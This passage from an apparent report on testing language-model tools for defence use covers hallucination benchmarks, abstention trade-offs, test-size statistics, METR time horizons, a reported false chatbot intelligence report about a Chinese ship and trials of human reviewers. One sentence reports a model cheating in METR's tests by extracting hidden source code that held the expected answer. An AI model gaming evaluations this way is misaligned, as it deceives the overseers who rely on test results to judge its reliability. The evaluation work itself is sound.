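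Experts therefore need to grade some answers that the judge passed, or they can't estimate how many errors it misses. They should repeat the check when the model under test changes, since the judge may detect one model's errors more easily than another's.

A judge that is accurate enough to test a poor system may not be accurate enough to test a good one. The HalluLens judge was 95.56% accurate at marking answers as correct or incorrect. If it made mistakes equally often on right and wrong answers, it would mark about 4% of a perfect model's answers as incorrect. That error matters little when models are wrong half the time, but a great deal if the acceptance threshold is 2%.

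### HalluLens and the effect of refusing

A system can lower its error rate by answering fewer questions. Declining to answer because information is missing or uncertain is called abstention, and it is often the right response, but a tool that abstains from every question is useless even though it makes no false statements. HalluLens shows how much abstention can distort a comparison of error rates.

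Bang and colleagues, at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tested 13 models from 2024 or earlier. For one task, software wrote 5,000 short questions, such as who relieved General MacArthur in April 1951, from Wikipedia pages spread across ten levels of difficulty. It wrote new questions for each evaluation so that models could not have trained on them. The models had to answer from memory. The team assumed that the models' training data included Wikipedia, so it counted every refusal as a mistake.

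The table shows five of the models. The last column is calculated from the published figures by subtracting the refusals and correct answers from the total.

| Model | Refused | Wrong, as a share of attempted answers | Correct, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 48.4% | 8.7% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 31.6% | 11.6% |
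| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7% | 56.2% | 19.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 52.6% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.9% | 85.2% | 12.7% | 73.4% |

Of all 13 models, Llama 3.1 8B gave wrong answers to the smallest share of the questions, but it also gave the fewest right answers. A buyer who counted only false statements would have chosen it, although nearly half of its answers were wrong. Testers should therefore always report accuracy among attempted answers beside the share of questions answered.

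The choice between the larger models depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. GPT-4o gave about 21 more correct answers per 100 questions than Llama 3.1 405B, and about 32 more wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more than about two-thirds as much harm as a right answer does good, the Llama model is the better choice. In much intelligence work, a wrong answer does far more harm than that.

A model can look safer by writing less, much as it can by refusing. In another HalluLens task, models wrote longer answers, and software divided them into claims and checked each one against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 65.2% of Claude 3 Haiku's claims and 57.0% of Claude 3 Sonnet's, but Sonnet made more supported claims per answer. A score that combined the two measures put them almost level, at 58.5%. For an intelligence summary, testers should therefore count the important facts the model left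 out as well as the false claims it included.

The third task used questions about things that do not exist, which a model should refuse to answer. The team invented names by methods such as mixing real ones. One question was about an animal called "Penapis lusitanica". A defence tester could do the same with a made-up radar designation, after checking that no real system uses it.

A test set needs questions that the documents answer and questions that they do not. With 160 of the first kind and 40 of the second, testers can report the share of the 160 that the tool answered, its accuracy on those answers, and the share of the 40 for which it invented an answer.

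False-refusal rates can also use different denominators. The Singapore pilot measured the share of requests refused by Changi Airport's chatbot that it should have answered. HalluLens divides the number of wrongly refused questions by the number of answerable questions. Suppose a tool receives 950 answerable and 50 unanswerable requests, and refuses 50, of which 20 were answerable. Its false-refusal rate is 40% by the airport's measure and 2.1% by HalluLens's.

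### Old scores and newer models

HalluLens is now mainly of historical interest, but its results are still cited. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue that the Pentagon adopts models faster than it can evaluate them. They cite HalluLens for the claim that "frontier models", the most capable available, hallucinate on roughly 27% to 85% of short factual queries and invent answers about nonexistent things up to 94% of the time.

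The 27% figure is for Llama 3.1 405B and the 85% figure is for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model that was not at the frontier even in 2024. Both are shares of attempted answers. As shares of all questions, the 13 models' results range from about 8% to 75%. These figures do not describe the models that the Pentagon was adopting in August 2026, though Kane and Chaudhry's argument about evaluation may well be right.

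In *警惕 AI“信口开河”*, a later comparison from the University of Hong Kong that includes more capable models, 蒋, 鲁 and colleagues tested 37 Chinese and American models for factual and faithfulness errors. Two modes of GPT-5 came first and second, followed by the Claude 4 Opus series. According to HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models*, ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro series led the Chinese models, and the DeepSeek series was relatively weak. Overall, the models avoided faithfulness errors better than factual ones.

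This is encouraging for tools that give the model documents to answer from. But GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and vendors have released several generations of models since. The ranking also can't be used to predict how often a particular stack will misreport military documents.

### The warning about invented radars and bases

In August 2026, news outlets in several countries reported a Chinese warning that language models invent military data. The source was an article by Zhang Xianzhe, an engineer at the institute that designed China's J-20 and J-36 fighters. It appeared on 20 June in *Information Studies: Theory & Application*, a journal run by the state arms maker Norinco, according to MiGFlug's *China’s J-36 Designers Warn Against AI Hallucinations in Combat* (2026).

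Zhang wrote that models can invent an aircraft's length, payload, weapons, speed or combat radius, and get radar ranges and frequency bands wrong. Designers use such figures to decide how to shape an aircraft and which sensors to fit, so a wrong frequency band could lead them to build a stealth aircraft against a radar that does not exist. In *Галлюцинации ИИ добрались до военной авиации*, a Russian account of the warning, Antipov (2026) writes that models can also invent bases, units and troop movements. If analysts load these into a simulation, it will calculate the strength of forces that do not exist.

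The press accounts describe what could go wrong but report no experiment or error rates. The article is useful as an expert's list of failure modes but should not be cited as a measurement of how often they occur. MiGFlug suggests that the warning reads like the work of someone who has tried such a tool, but this is a guess.

A programme can turn the list into tests. Specialists could choose 100 values from verified records, such as the frequency band of a known radar, and add 30 questions about radars that do not exist. Software can also reject physically impossible answers, such as a mission without refuelling that takes an aircraft beyond its combat radius, but it can't catch a plausible invention, such as a combat radius of 1,100 kilometres for an aircraft whose real radius is 900. As Antipov points out, people find such errors only by comparing the answer with a reliable source, and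 checking every fact uses up much of the time the model saved.

### What the remedies reduce and what they leave

Sözcü's *Savaşları bir anda tersine çevirecek hata tespit edildi*, a Turkish account, lists several remedies Zhang proposed: restricting models to trusted military data, building searchable knowledge bases, writing clearer prompts and having different AI systems check one another. These are proposals without measured effects. Vendors also offer citations and confidence scores. A buyer should ask which error each of these reduces, by how much, and how it changes the number of questions answered.

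Retrieval gives a model facts that its training data lack. The Hong Kong result suggests that current designs are well founded, since models handled supplied material better than they recalled facts. To measure the benefit for one stack, testers can ask it the same 200 questions with search on and with search off, and count the right, wrong and declined answers. They should then look at the questions the model got right from memory but wrong with documents, because those show where retrieved passages misled it.

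Retrieval does not correct errors in the documents. Antipov reports that Zhang's article discusses a strike with many casualties, in which a machine had rated the target a priority and the intelligence was out of date. Bang and colleagues warn that a model may produce unfaithful output when its input contradicts what it learned in training. Testers can check for this by giving the model documents that contain a new, correct value for a radar parameter whose old value is widely published.

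Citations make an answer quicker to check if they point to the right passages. Testers need to measure both the share of citations that support their claims and the share of all claims that have a supporting citation. If an answer makes ten claims and cites a passage for eight of them, but only six of those passages support their claims, the two figures are 75% and 60%. A vendor who reports that "80% of claims carry a citation" has measured neither. Even a correct citation proves only that a document contains the claim, not that the claim is true, and it doesn't help a reader who never opens the document.

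Cross-checking can mean asking one model the same question in several ways, or asking a second model to look for errors. *多视角一致性校验的大语言模型幻觉检测* (孔, 钟 and 陈, 2025) describes a method of the first kind, which looks for inconsistencies from several perspectives. It needs neither outside sources nor access to the model's internals, so a customer who rents a closed model could use it. However, like the rewording tests described earlier, it misses an error that the model repeats every time.

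A second checking model helps most when its mistakes differ from the first one's. If two checkers each catch 90% of errors, together they miss 1% when their mistakes are independent, but 10% when they miss the same errors. If each also wrongly flags 5% of sound answers, independent checkers together flag nearly 10%, which gives analysts more false alarms to investigate. Testers should measure the pair on the same answers, because multiplying the two published miss rates assumes that the models' mistakes are independent, which may not be true of models trained on similar text.

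A confidence score is a number meant to show how likely an answer is to be right. An analyst could use it to decide which answers to check first, or the stack could abstain when the score falls below a set level. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) examines whether such scores track hallucination on RAGTruth and the three HalluLens tasks. RAGTruth is a benchmark in which people have marked the unsupported words in answers based on supplied documents. In the HalluLens tasks, models answer from memory. Testing both is sensible because a score that works for recalled facts may not work for misread documents.

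A buyer can run a simple version of this test by sorting 500 marked answers by confidence and comparing the error rates in the upper and lower halves. If the overall error rate is 8%, the score is nearly worthless when the halves have error rates of 7% and 9%, but useful for deciding what to check when the rates are 2% and 14%. Even then, about five of the 250 most confident answers are wrong, and an analyst who checks only the less confident half will pass them on.

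Using the score to trigger abstention brings back the trade-off in HalluLens. If the stack declines the half of the questions with the lowest confidence scores, the error rate among its remaining answers falls from 8% to 2%, but it withholds 215 correct answers to stop 35 wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what analysts do with a declined question. Looking up the answer themselves takes time, and if the deadline prevents that, the commander gets no answer to half of the questions.

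Contractors often add several remedies for hallucination at once. Testers should ask them to test each one separately on the same held-out questions. Otherwise, an improvement from better search could hide a citation feature that adds nothing or a filter that refuses legitimate requests.

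## How many tests are enough

A contractor's report that its tool passed a test without error does not show that the tool is free of errors. A tool that gets one answer in 100 wrong still has an 82% chance of answering 20 questions in a row correctly. The error rate that a run without errors can rule out depends on the number of tests and how much new information each one adds.

### What a clean run proves

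Suppose a tool gives a wrong answer with probability p, and the tests are independent, so that the result of one does not change the chances in the next. The chance of a right answer is 1 − p, and the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, testers need enough questions to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With p = 0.01 the formula gives 298.1, so it takes 299 tests without a failure to support an error rate below 1%. Supporting an error rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 such tests. Dividing three by the error rate gives nearly the same answers.

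"95% confidence" means that a tool with an error rate of 1% or more would pass such a test at most 5% of the time, not that this tool has a 95% chance of being below 1%. A contractor who can try again with new questions is more likely to pass, even if the tool is no better. Over ten attempts, a tool with an error rate of exactly 1% has a 40% chance of at least one run without errors, so test reports should list every attempt.

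Short tests prove little, even when the system passes all of them. Twenty tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 14%, at 95% confidence. The textbook formula for a margin of error doesn't help, because it uses the observed failure rate and gives a margin of zero when there are no failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against formulas of this kind for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and its examples include a public benchmark with only 20 questions.

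The zero-failure rule also often rejects good tools. A tool with an error rate of 0.5% meets a 1% standard, yet it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 tests without a failure. Testers can allow one failure in 473 tests or two in 628 and keep the same confidence. The same tool would pass the 628-test version 39% of the time. Testers have to choose the number of tests and allowed failures before they start, because a team that extends a test after each failure will eventually pass almost any tool close to the standard.

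### The demand for "five nines"

Craig Martell, then head of the CDAO, said a soldier who asks a language model how to set up new equipment needs "five nines", or 99.999% accuracy. A wrong connection could make the equipment blow up, he said at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2023, according to VentureBeat.

Under the zero-failure rule, proving five-nines reliability, or about one wrong answer in 100,000, would take about 300,000 independent tests without a failure. If a specialist needs two minutes to check each answer, the checking takes 10,000 hours. Software could mark the answers faster, but the model judge in HalluLens was wrong about more than 4% of answers, which is far too many for this purpose. The answer key would also have to be almost perfect, since one faulty entry in 1,000 would produce some 300 false failures. Testers would have to repeat all this work for each new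 model, and to finish within the Pentagon's 30-day target for deploying new models, they would have to get through 10,000 questions a day.

A vendor who claims 99.999% reliability for a tool that answers free-form questions has almost certainly not demonstrated that figure through testing. The buyer should ask how many independent tests support it and what counted as an error.

Martell's demand for reliability may still be reasonable where a wrong answer could kill someone, but the programme has to get most of that reliability from outside the model. The tool could display the approved page of the manual instead of writing its own instructions, or the manufacturer could use plugs that fit only the right socket.

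Another option is a separate check on the answers. If the model is wrong 0.1% of the time, the check misses 1% of wrong answers, and the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, one wrong answer in 100,000 gets through. In principle, testers can support these rates with 2,995 clean tests of the model and 299 of the check. But the check must be tested on wrong answers, and the model would take about 300,000 tests to produce 299 of them. Testers would have to plant errors instead, and planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones.

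### Related questions and repeated runs

Questions about the same document are rarely independent. If the software can't read a bad scan, the tool will probably fail most questions about it. A correlation of 0 means that the results are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that all the questions about a document pass or fail together. With N questions, m of them on each document, and a correlation of r, the test set is worth this many independent questions:

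N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Take 1,000 questions drawn from 50 documents, 20 on each, with a correlation of 0.2. They are worth 1,000 ÷ 4.8, or about 208. A clean run then supports an error rate below about 1.4%, not the 0.3% that 1,000 independent tests would support. The same formula shows where extra effort pays:

| Documents | Questions on each | Total questions | Worth in independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|
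| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 208 |
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 227 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 556 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If a test asks 1,000 questions about 50 documents, doubling the number of questions adds almost nothing, but spreading the original 1,000 questions over 200 documents more than doubles their value. Testers have to estimate the correlation between failures on the same document from earlier tests that produced some failures, because it can't be measured from a run without any.

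Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) set out the statistics for language-model tests. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, notes that the proper standard error, a common measure of uncertainty, can be more than three times the one testers usually report. If it is three times as large, the effective size of the test set is a ninth of its apparent size.

Running one prompt repeatedly is the extreme case. If an error appears on average in one run out of twenty, like the double count of launchers described earlier, there is a 40% chance of seeing it at least once in ten runs and a 95% chance in 59 runs. But 299 runs of that prompt without an error are evidence of a low error rate only for that prompt.

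METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do, runs each of its software tasks six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, the correlation between runs of the same task is about 0.67.

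The port tool's requirements included 50 questions run ten times each. If runs of the same question were as correlated as GPT-5's, those 500 runs would be equivalent to about 71 independent tests, and even a thousand runs of each question would be equivalent to no more than 75. The correlation may well be lower for questions about documents, but testers who want to know how the tool handles new questions should still spend most of their time writing new questions.

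### Errors over a chain of steps

A logistics agent that checks stock, compares suppliers, fills in forms and places an order may take 20 steps to do one job. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the failures are unrelated, the job succeeds 0.99²⁰ of the time, or about 82%. The contractor could then truthfully report 99% success on every step of an agent that fails at almost one job in five.

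For a 20-step job to succeed 99% of the time, each step must succeed about 99.95% of the time, and testers need nearly 6,000 tests of each step without a failure to support that figure. They will usually learn more from testing complete jobs. A run of 299 jobs without a failure supports an error rate below 1%, and it includes the hand-overs between steps, which separate tests leave out. Multiplying the success rates of the steps can also give a figure for the whole job that is too low or too high. An agent may notice an early mistake and correct it, or it may pick the wrong unit at the start and carry out the other 19 steps perfectly for that unit.

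### How the reliability bar changes the result

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR runs the model on tasks of many lengths, fits a curve of success against length, and finds where the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

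In December 2025, METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, at 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% reduced the horizon by a factor of almost 11 for the same model and tests.

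These figures are also very uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) measured the same model again in January on a larger set of 228 tasks. The 50% horizon rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks; the others were estimates. For the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

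Newer models are close to the limit of what METR's tests can measure. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a 50% horizon of about 16 hours. METR calls its measurements above that point unreliable. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the model's 80% horizon as 4 hours. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

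In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success threshold does not measure reliable performance, and that there are no data for thresholds of 95% or 99%. He is right for most defence uses. A model that succeeds half the time can still be useful for writing code that a programmer will test at once, but not for reading reports that nobody has time to check.

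METR does not report a 99% horizon because doing so would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. A buyer cannot work it out from the published figures either, so one who needs 99% reliability has to test at that level. Extending the curve through the two results for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, which is not a credible estimate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, so the simple curve fails in the range this calculation crosses.

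### Setting the thresholds

The Decoder's *Top Pentagon official warns against use of generative AI in military* reports that Martell also asked for acceptance conditions that differ by use, similar to those for autonomous driving. A programme can set these conditions by working backwards from how much harm it will accept.

Take an invented assistant that answers mechanics' questions about generators. Mechanics will ask it about 2,000 questions a year on high-voltage connections, and a meter test catches 19 out of 20 wrong connections before anyone switches on the power. The commander will accept no more than one dangerous connection in ten years. The highest acceptable error rate is then 1 ÷ (20,000 × 0.05), or 0.1%. Less serious errors can have looser thresholds:

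| What an error could do | Example | Acceptance threshold for errors | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill or injure someone | Wrong high-voltage connection | Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Damage equipment or delay a mission | Wrong type of oil | Below 1% | 299 |
| Waste a few minutes | Wrong page number in the manual | Below 5% | 59 |

Each row needs its own tests and its own result, because a good overall score can hide a high error rate in a dangerous category. Suppose the assistant answers 985 of 1,000 questions correctly and passes an overall threshold of 98%. If 12 of its 15 errors were among 30 questions about high-voltage connections, it got 40% of those questions wrong, and such mistakes could kill a mechanic. Even 30 correct answers out of 30 would support only the claim that the error rate for that category is below about 10%.

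Success rates often differ widely between types of task. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents succeeded in 79% of tasks to monitor training runs but only 25% of tasks to write software for running models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

A threshold can also be based on current human performance. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work at Epoch AI, a research organisation, and compared them with the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None met that standard, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's index of general capability.

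Such comparisons need large samples when errors are rare. If mechanics with the paper manual are wrong 2% of the time and mechanics with the assistant 1%, each group has to answer about 2,300 separate questions for the test to have an 80% chance of showing the difference. For grave errors, matching human accuracy may not be enough, because a fault can make the assistant give the same wrong answer in every workshop on the same day, while one mechanic's misunderstanding affects one workshop.

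Testers also need to decide in advance what counts as a failure. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored runs in which the model cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

Fixing everything in advance conflicts with some practical experience. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* warns that a programme's first metrics will not be the right ones. It also says that AI makes "how much test is enough?" harder to answer, and it gives no number. Its advice to keep some data back for later resolves most of the conflict, because a programme can then correct a bad threshold if it records the reason and tests against the new threshold with unused cases.

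### Different conditions, different error rate

All these calculations assume that the test questions are a random sample of what users will ask. Testers choose edge cases because they are hard, so they have to weight the failure rate under each condition by how often that condition occurs in use. Suppose the port tool is wrong on 0.5% of ordinary questions and on 12% of those where reports contradict each other. If contradictions affect 5% of questions, the overall error rate is about 1.1%. In a crisis they might affect 40%, and the rate would rise to 5.1% with no change in the tool.

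Data from AI companies suggest how large the gap between test results and real work can be. Naam calculates from these data that models reach 80% success on tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for unclear assignments and faulty tools. On METR's tests, Mythos Preview reached 80% success on tasks that take people 4 hours. The comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from messier work, because the models differ and METR times people who know less about a task than staff who do that work every day. It also covers software and research, not military analysis.

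*From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, describes the usual standard of reliability as accurate, robust and repeated results under a system's expected conditions of use. A test report should state those conditions and how often each occurred, so a headquarters can compare them with its own work. The port tool's 1.1% gives no assurance for the first week of a war if the sample came from a quiet month.

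## Testing the operator and the model together

Programmes often answer worries about hallucination by saying that a human checks the output. That claim needs testing as much as a vendor's claim about a model. Testers have to measure how many errors the reviewers catch, how long they need and how many correct answers they reject. In spring 2026 an analyst using a chatbot did not catch a false report about a Chinese ship, and US forces prepared to act on it.

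### The false report on a Chinese ship

CNN first reported the story on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relied on unnamed sources. Other outlets have repeated the story without independently confirming it.

It began when US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii reported intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about this intelligence. The chatbot's answer combined public information with secret signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The ship was in the Middle East, and the United States was at war with Iran at the time.

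The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard form of an intelligence report, and sent the report out. Military decision-makers are used to treating such reports as reliable, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. Four sources told CNN that the military made plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and one of those two and another source said aircraft were already in the air, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War With China* (2026). Officials looked more closely at the report only just before the planned operation. They found that the analyst had used AI to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the boarding did not go ahead.

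One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", though the second remark is a personal judgement. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* (2026) points out that the public evidence is not enough to establish whether a boarding would have led to fighting.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Nobody has published the ship's name, the date, or what checks the analyst made, and it is unclear whether anyone else reviewed the report before it went out. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that three senators have since asked for an investigation.

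The retellings disagree about who combined the public and secret material. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China with false intel* describes the chatbot doing it, whereas The Indian Express describes the analyst giving the chatbot the mixture. This matters to testers because if the chatbot fetched the material, its search may have returned a record about another ship. If the analyst supplied everything, the search played no part, and the likely causes are the model, the prompt or the documents. Testers could settle this in minutes with a log of the question and the passages.

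### Where a test or a rule could have caught it

The error passed through several stages before anyone found it. The table gives a test and a rule for each one.

| Stage | Test before fielding | Rule in use |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot identifies the cargo | Manifests whose true cargo testers know, including some that do not reveal it | The tool must state when the records do not identify the cargo |
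| The analyst accepts the answer | Planted errors, to measure how many analysts catch | The analyst opens the manifest entry before using the claim |
| AI writes the report | A comparison of every claim, and every "possibly", before and after formatting | The report marks each AI-derived claim and its source |
| The report goes out | A trial of the release check with false reports among true ones | A second analyst checks the claim against the original records |
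| Commanders plan an operation | An exercise in which one report behind a proposed boarding is false | Nobody moves forces on an AI-derived claim until someone has traced it to the original record |

It is unclear from the public accounts which of these would have worked. The analyst may have opened the manifest and misread it as the chatbot did. A second analyst working to the same deadline might also have approved the report. The late check did work, but armed personnel were already getting ready by then, and the accounts don't include what prompted officials to look.

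A programme also needs evidence that people follow its written rules. If analysts have to open the original record, the software can log whether they did. If the log shows that they opened it for only 120 of 200 released reports, they ignored the rule 40% of the time. US officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under inconsistent instructions, with no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before operational use. A headquarters may therefore receive a report and wrongly assume that the originating unit made certain checks.

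### The arithmetic of human review

Suppose a model makes an error in 5% of its reports. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors let through one report in five of those that are wrong:

0.05 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.01, or 1% of all reports

Under time pressure the same reviewers catch only 50%:

0.05 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.025, or 2.5% of all reports

If the model makes an error in 5% of reports, 1,000 reports will contain 50 errors. Hurried reviewers would miss 25 of them, while unhurried reviewers using the same model would miss 10. To reduce the missed errors to 10 with hurried reviewers, the contractor would have to cut the model's error rate to 2%.

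A more accurate model can leave more errors after review, because reviewers may check less after a long run of correct reports. If the error rate falls to 2% but reviewers now catch only 40% of the errors, 1.2% of reports are wrong after review, slightly more than the 1% that careful reviewers let through with the worse model. A programme can't assume that its old detection rate still holds after an upgrade.

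A second reviewer, like a second checking model, adds little if the first misses the same errors. People may also check less when they know a colleague has already approved a report. If each reviewer catches 80% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, the second reviewer reduces the 10 errors left by the first to 2. If the second catches only 30% of those 10, 7 remain.

Reviewers, like model judges, also raise false alarms. If they reject 10% of the 950 correct reports, they send back 95 correct reports along with the 40 false ones they catch.

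Report volume matters too, because a tool can lower the error rate and still increase the number of false reports. One of CNN's sources made a similar point: "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." Suppose a section used to issue 400 reports a month, of which 2% were wrong, and now issues 1,000 with the tool, of which 1% are wrong. The error rate has halved, but the number of false reports has risen from 8 to 10.

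### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Under-reliance is the opposite tendency, to reject or ignore output that is correct. An analyst who distrusts the port tool may spend an hour recounting launchers that it had counted correctly, or may leave a real warning out of the daily assessment.

Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, say that military users have shown both tendencies with earlier automation, depending on how designers presented the system and what feedback it gave. They criticise the Pentagon's technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale of how mature a technology is, partly because the scale doesn't measure whether people trust a system appropriately. Their alternative has five criteria for fielding, one of which is "human readiness".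 It covers whether users understand what the system can and can't do, and whether there are procedures for using its output and clear doctrine on human oversight. Browne and Bailey offer no experiment to support this standard, and they focus mainly on narrow AI in combat systems, although they include language software for intelligence analysis.

Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that younger analysts who are used to AI tools may trust them too readily, and that the tools increase the pressure to publish quickly. Both claims are plausible but are opinions. A trial can check the first by comparing new and experienced analysts on the same cases, and the second by varying the deadline.

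In their hazard analysis, Charnetzki and Pomales suggest using trust instruments in user tests. These instruments are usually questionnaires about how far people trust a system. The analysis reports no detection rate that a programme could use. Questionnaires can help explain behaviour, but they can't replace a record of it, because an analyst may tick "I always verify the output" and then approve twenty answers without opening a source.

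One way to measure both faults is to have analysts answer each question alone, then see the tool's answer and decide whether to change their own. Take 100 questions, with invented results:

| | Tool is right | Tool is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst is right at first | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Analyst is wrong at first | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

On the 16 questions where only the tool is right, the analyst accepts its answer on 8 and loses the other 8 through under-reliance. On the 6 questions where only the analyst is right, the analyst switches to the tool's wrong answer on 3, losing them through over-reliance. The final score is 80 + 8 − 3 = 85, which is better than the analyst alone but worse than the tool alone. Perfect judgement about when to trust the tool would have produced 96.

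In this example under-reliance loses more correct answers, so telling analysts to be more suspicious could make the total worse. But the two kinds of loss may not be equally serious. If one of the 3 errors sends a boarding party to the wrong ship, it outweighs several missed improvements. Testers should therefore report the two kinds separately and break each down by severity.

This design makes people commit to an answer first, which encourages thinking they may not do at a busy desk. The design is useful for diagnosis, but a programme also needs a trial in which analysts work as they normally would.

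### A trial with planted errors

Such a trial for a cargo-analysis tool could involve 40 typical analysts and two sets of 50 cases, each case with manifests, port records and earlier reports. Specialists decide the right answer to every case beforehand. The team randomly assigns analysts to use the tool or to join a control group that uses only the current search software. Both groups have the same documents and deadlines. The groups then switch conditions and work on the other set of cases, so nobody sees a case twice. Half of each group starts with each set, in case one set is harder.

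Having analysts switch between working with and without the tool halfway through the test lets testers compare each analyst's performance in both conditions. Analysts can carry habits from the first half into the second, so the first half is worth analysing separately.

The best planted errors are mistakes the tool made in earlier tests, with its own confident wording and citations. An obvious error, such as an absurd cargo weight, would make analysts look better than they are. The set should include a record from the wrong ship, a claim that omits its source's "possibly", an outdated report and a conclusion that no document supports. A specialist who hasn't seen the answer key should confirm that each error is detectable from the material the analysts will have. Some correct answers should also be surprising, or analysts could score well by rejecting anything unusual. The trial should run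 on an exercise network, where a planted claim can't reach a real headquarters.

**How many errors to plant.** If 5% of the tool's answers are wrong, as in real use, the 40 analysts see only 100 errors in 2,000 cases. A measured detection rate of 80% has a margin of about 8 percentage points either way, and more if some analysts are much better than others. Planting errors in 20% of the cases gives 400 errors and a margin of about 4 points, but analysts who keep finding mistakes may become more alert. Testers can use the higher rate to compare versions of the interface, and test a separate group at the real rate to see whether detection falls.

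Analysts in the trial should handle their usual number of cases, with the usual interruptions, during their normal hours. Part of the trial should use a crisis deadline. Even so, analysts who know they are being watched will probably check more carefully than usual, so the measured detection rate is likely to be too high.

The software logs when analysts receive an answer, open a source, change the text and submit it. Testers record whether the analyst noticed each error and whether the correction was right, since an analyst may notice that the model named the wrong cargo and then replace it with another wrong one. They also count the correct answers that analysts rejected.

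The last measure is the quality of the decision. Officers playing the commander read the finished reports and choose whether to board the ship, keep watching it or ask for more information. Judges who don't know which reports came from the tool score these choices. They should score the reasoning as well as the outcome, because an officer can reason soundly from poor information and be wrong about the cargo.

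Suppose that under a crisis deadline, 7% of reports written with the tool are wrong, compared with 3% in the control group. The programme may then ban the tool for cargo identification but keep it for searching the records.

### Explanations, citations and warnings

Contractors may propose interface features to help analysts review the model's answers. A trial can test each feature by showing all the analysts the same answers but giving only some of them the feature.

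A model's explanation of its answer is also generated text, and may make a wrong answer more convincing. Suppose that with explanations, analysts accept 90% of right answers instead of 80%, and 50% of wrong answers instead of 40%. They have become more willing to agree, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, analysts now accept 95 more right answers and 5 more wrong ones. This could be a good trade-off for routine summaries and a very bad one for reports that may lead to the use of force.

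Even analysts who open a citation may misjudge what it supports. A citation to the Chinese ship's manifest, for example, might have supported the claim that a certain item was aboard but not the conclusion that it was for a nuclear weapons programme. The interface should put the two on separate lines, with the first labelled as a quotation from a record and the second as the model's inference. Each quotation needs the date, the ship's name and the type of source beside it. Testers can then measure how long analysts take to reach the passage and how often they notice when it doesn't support the claim. A version that displays the passage beside the answer is worth testing separately.

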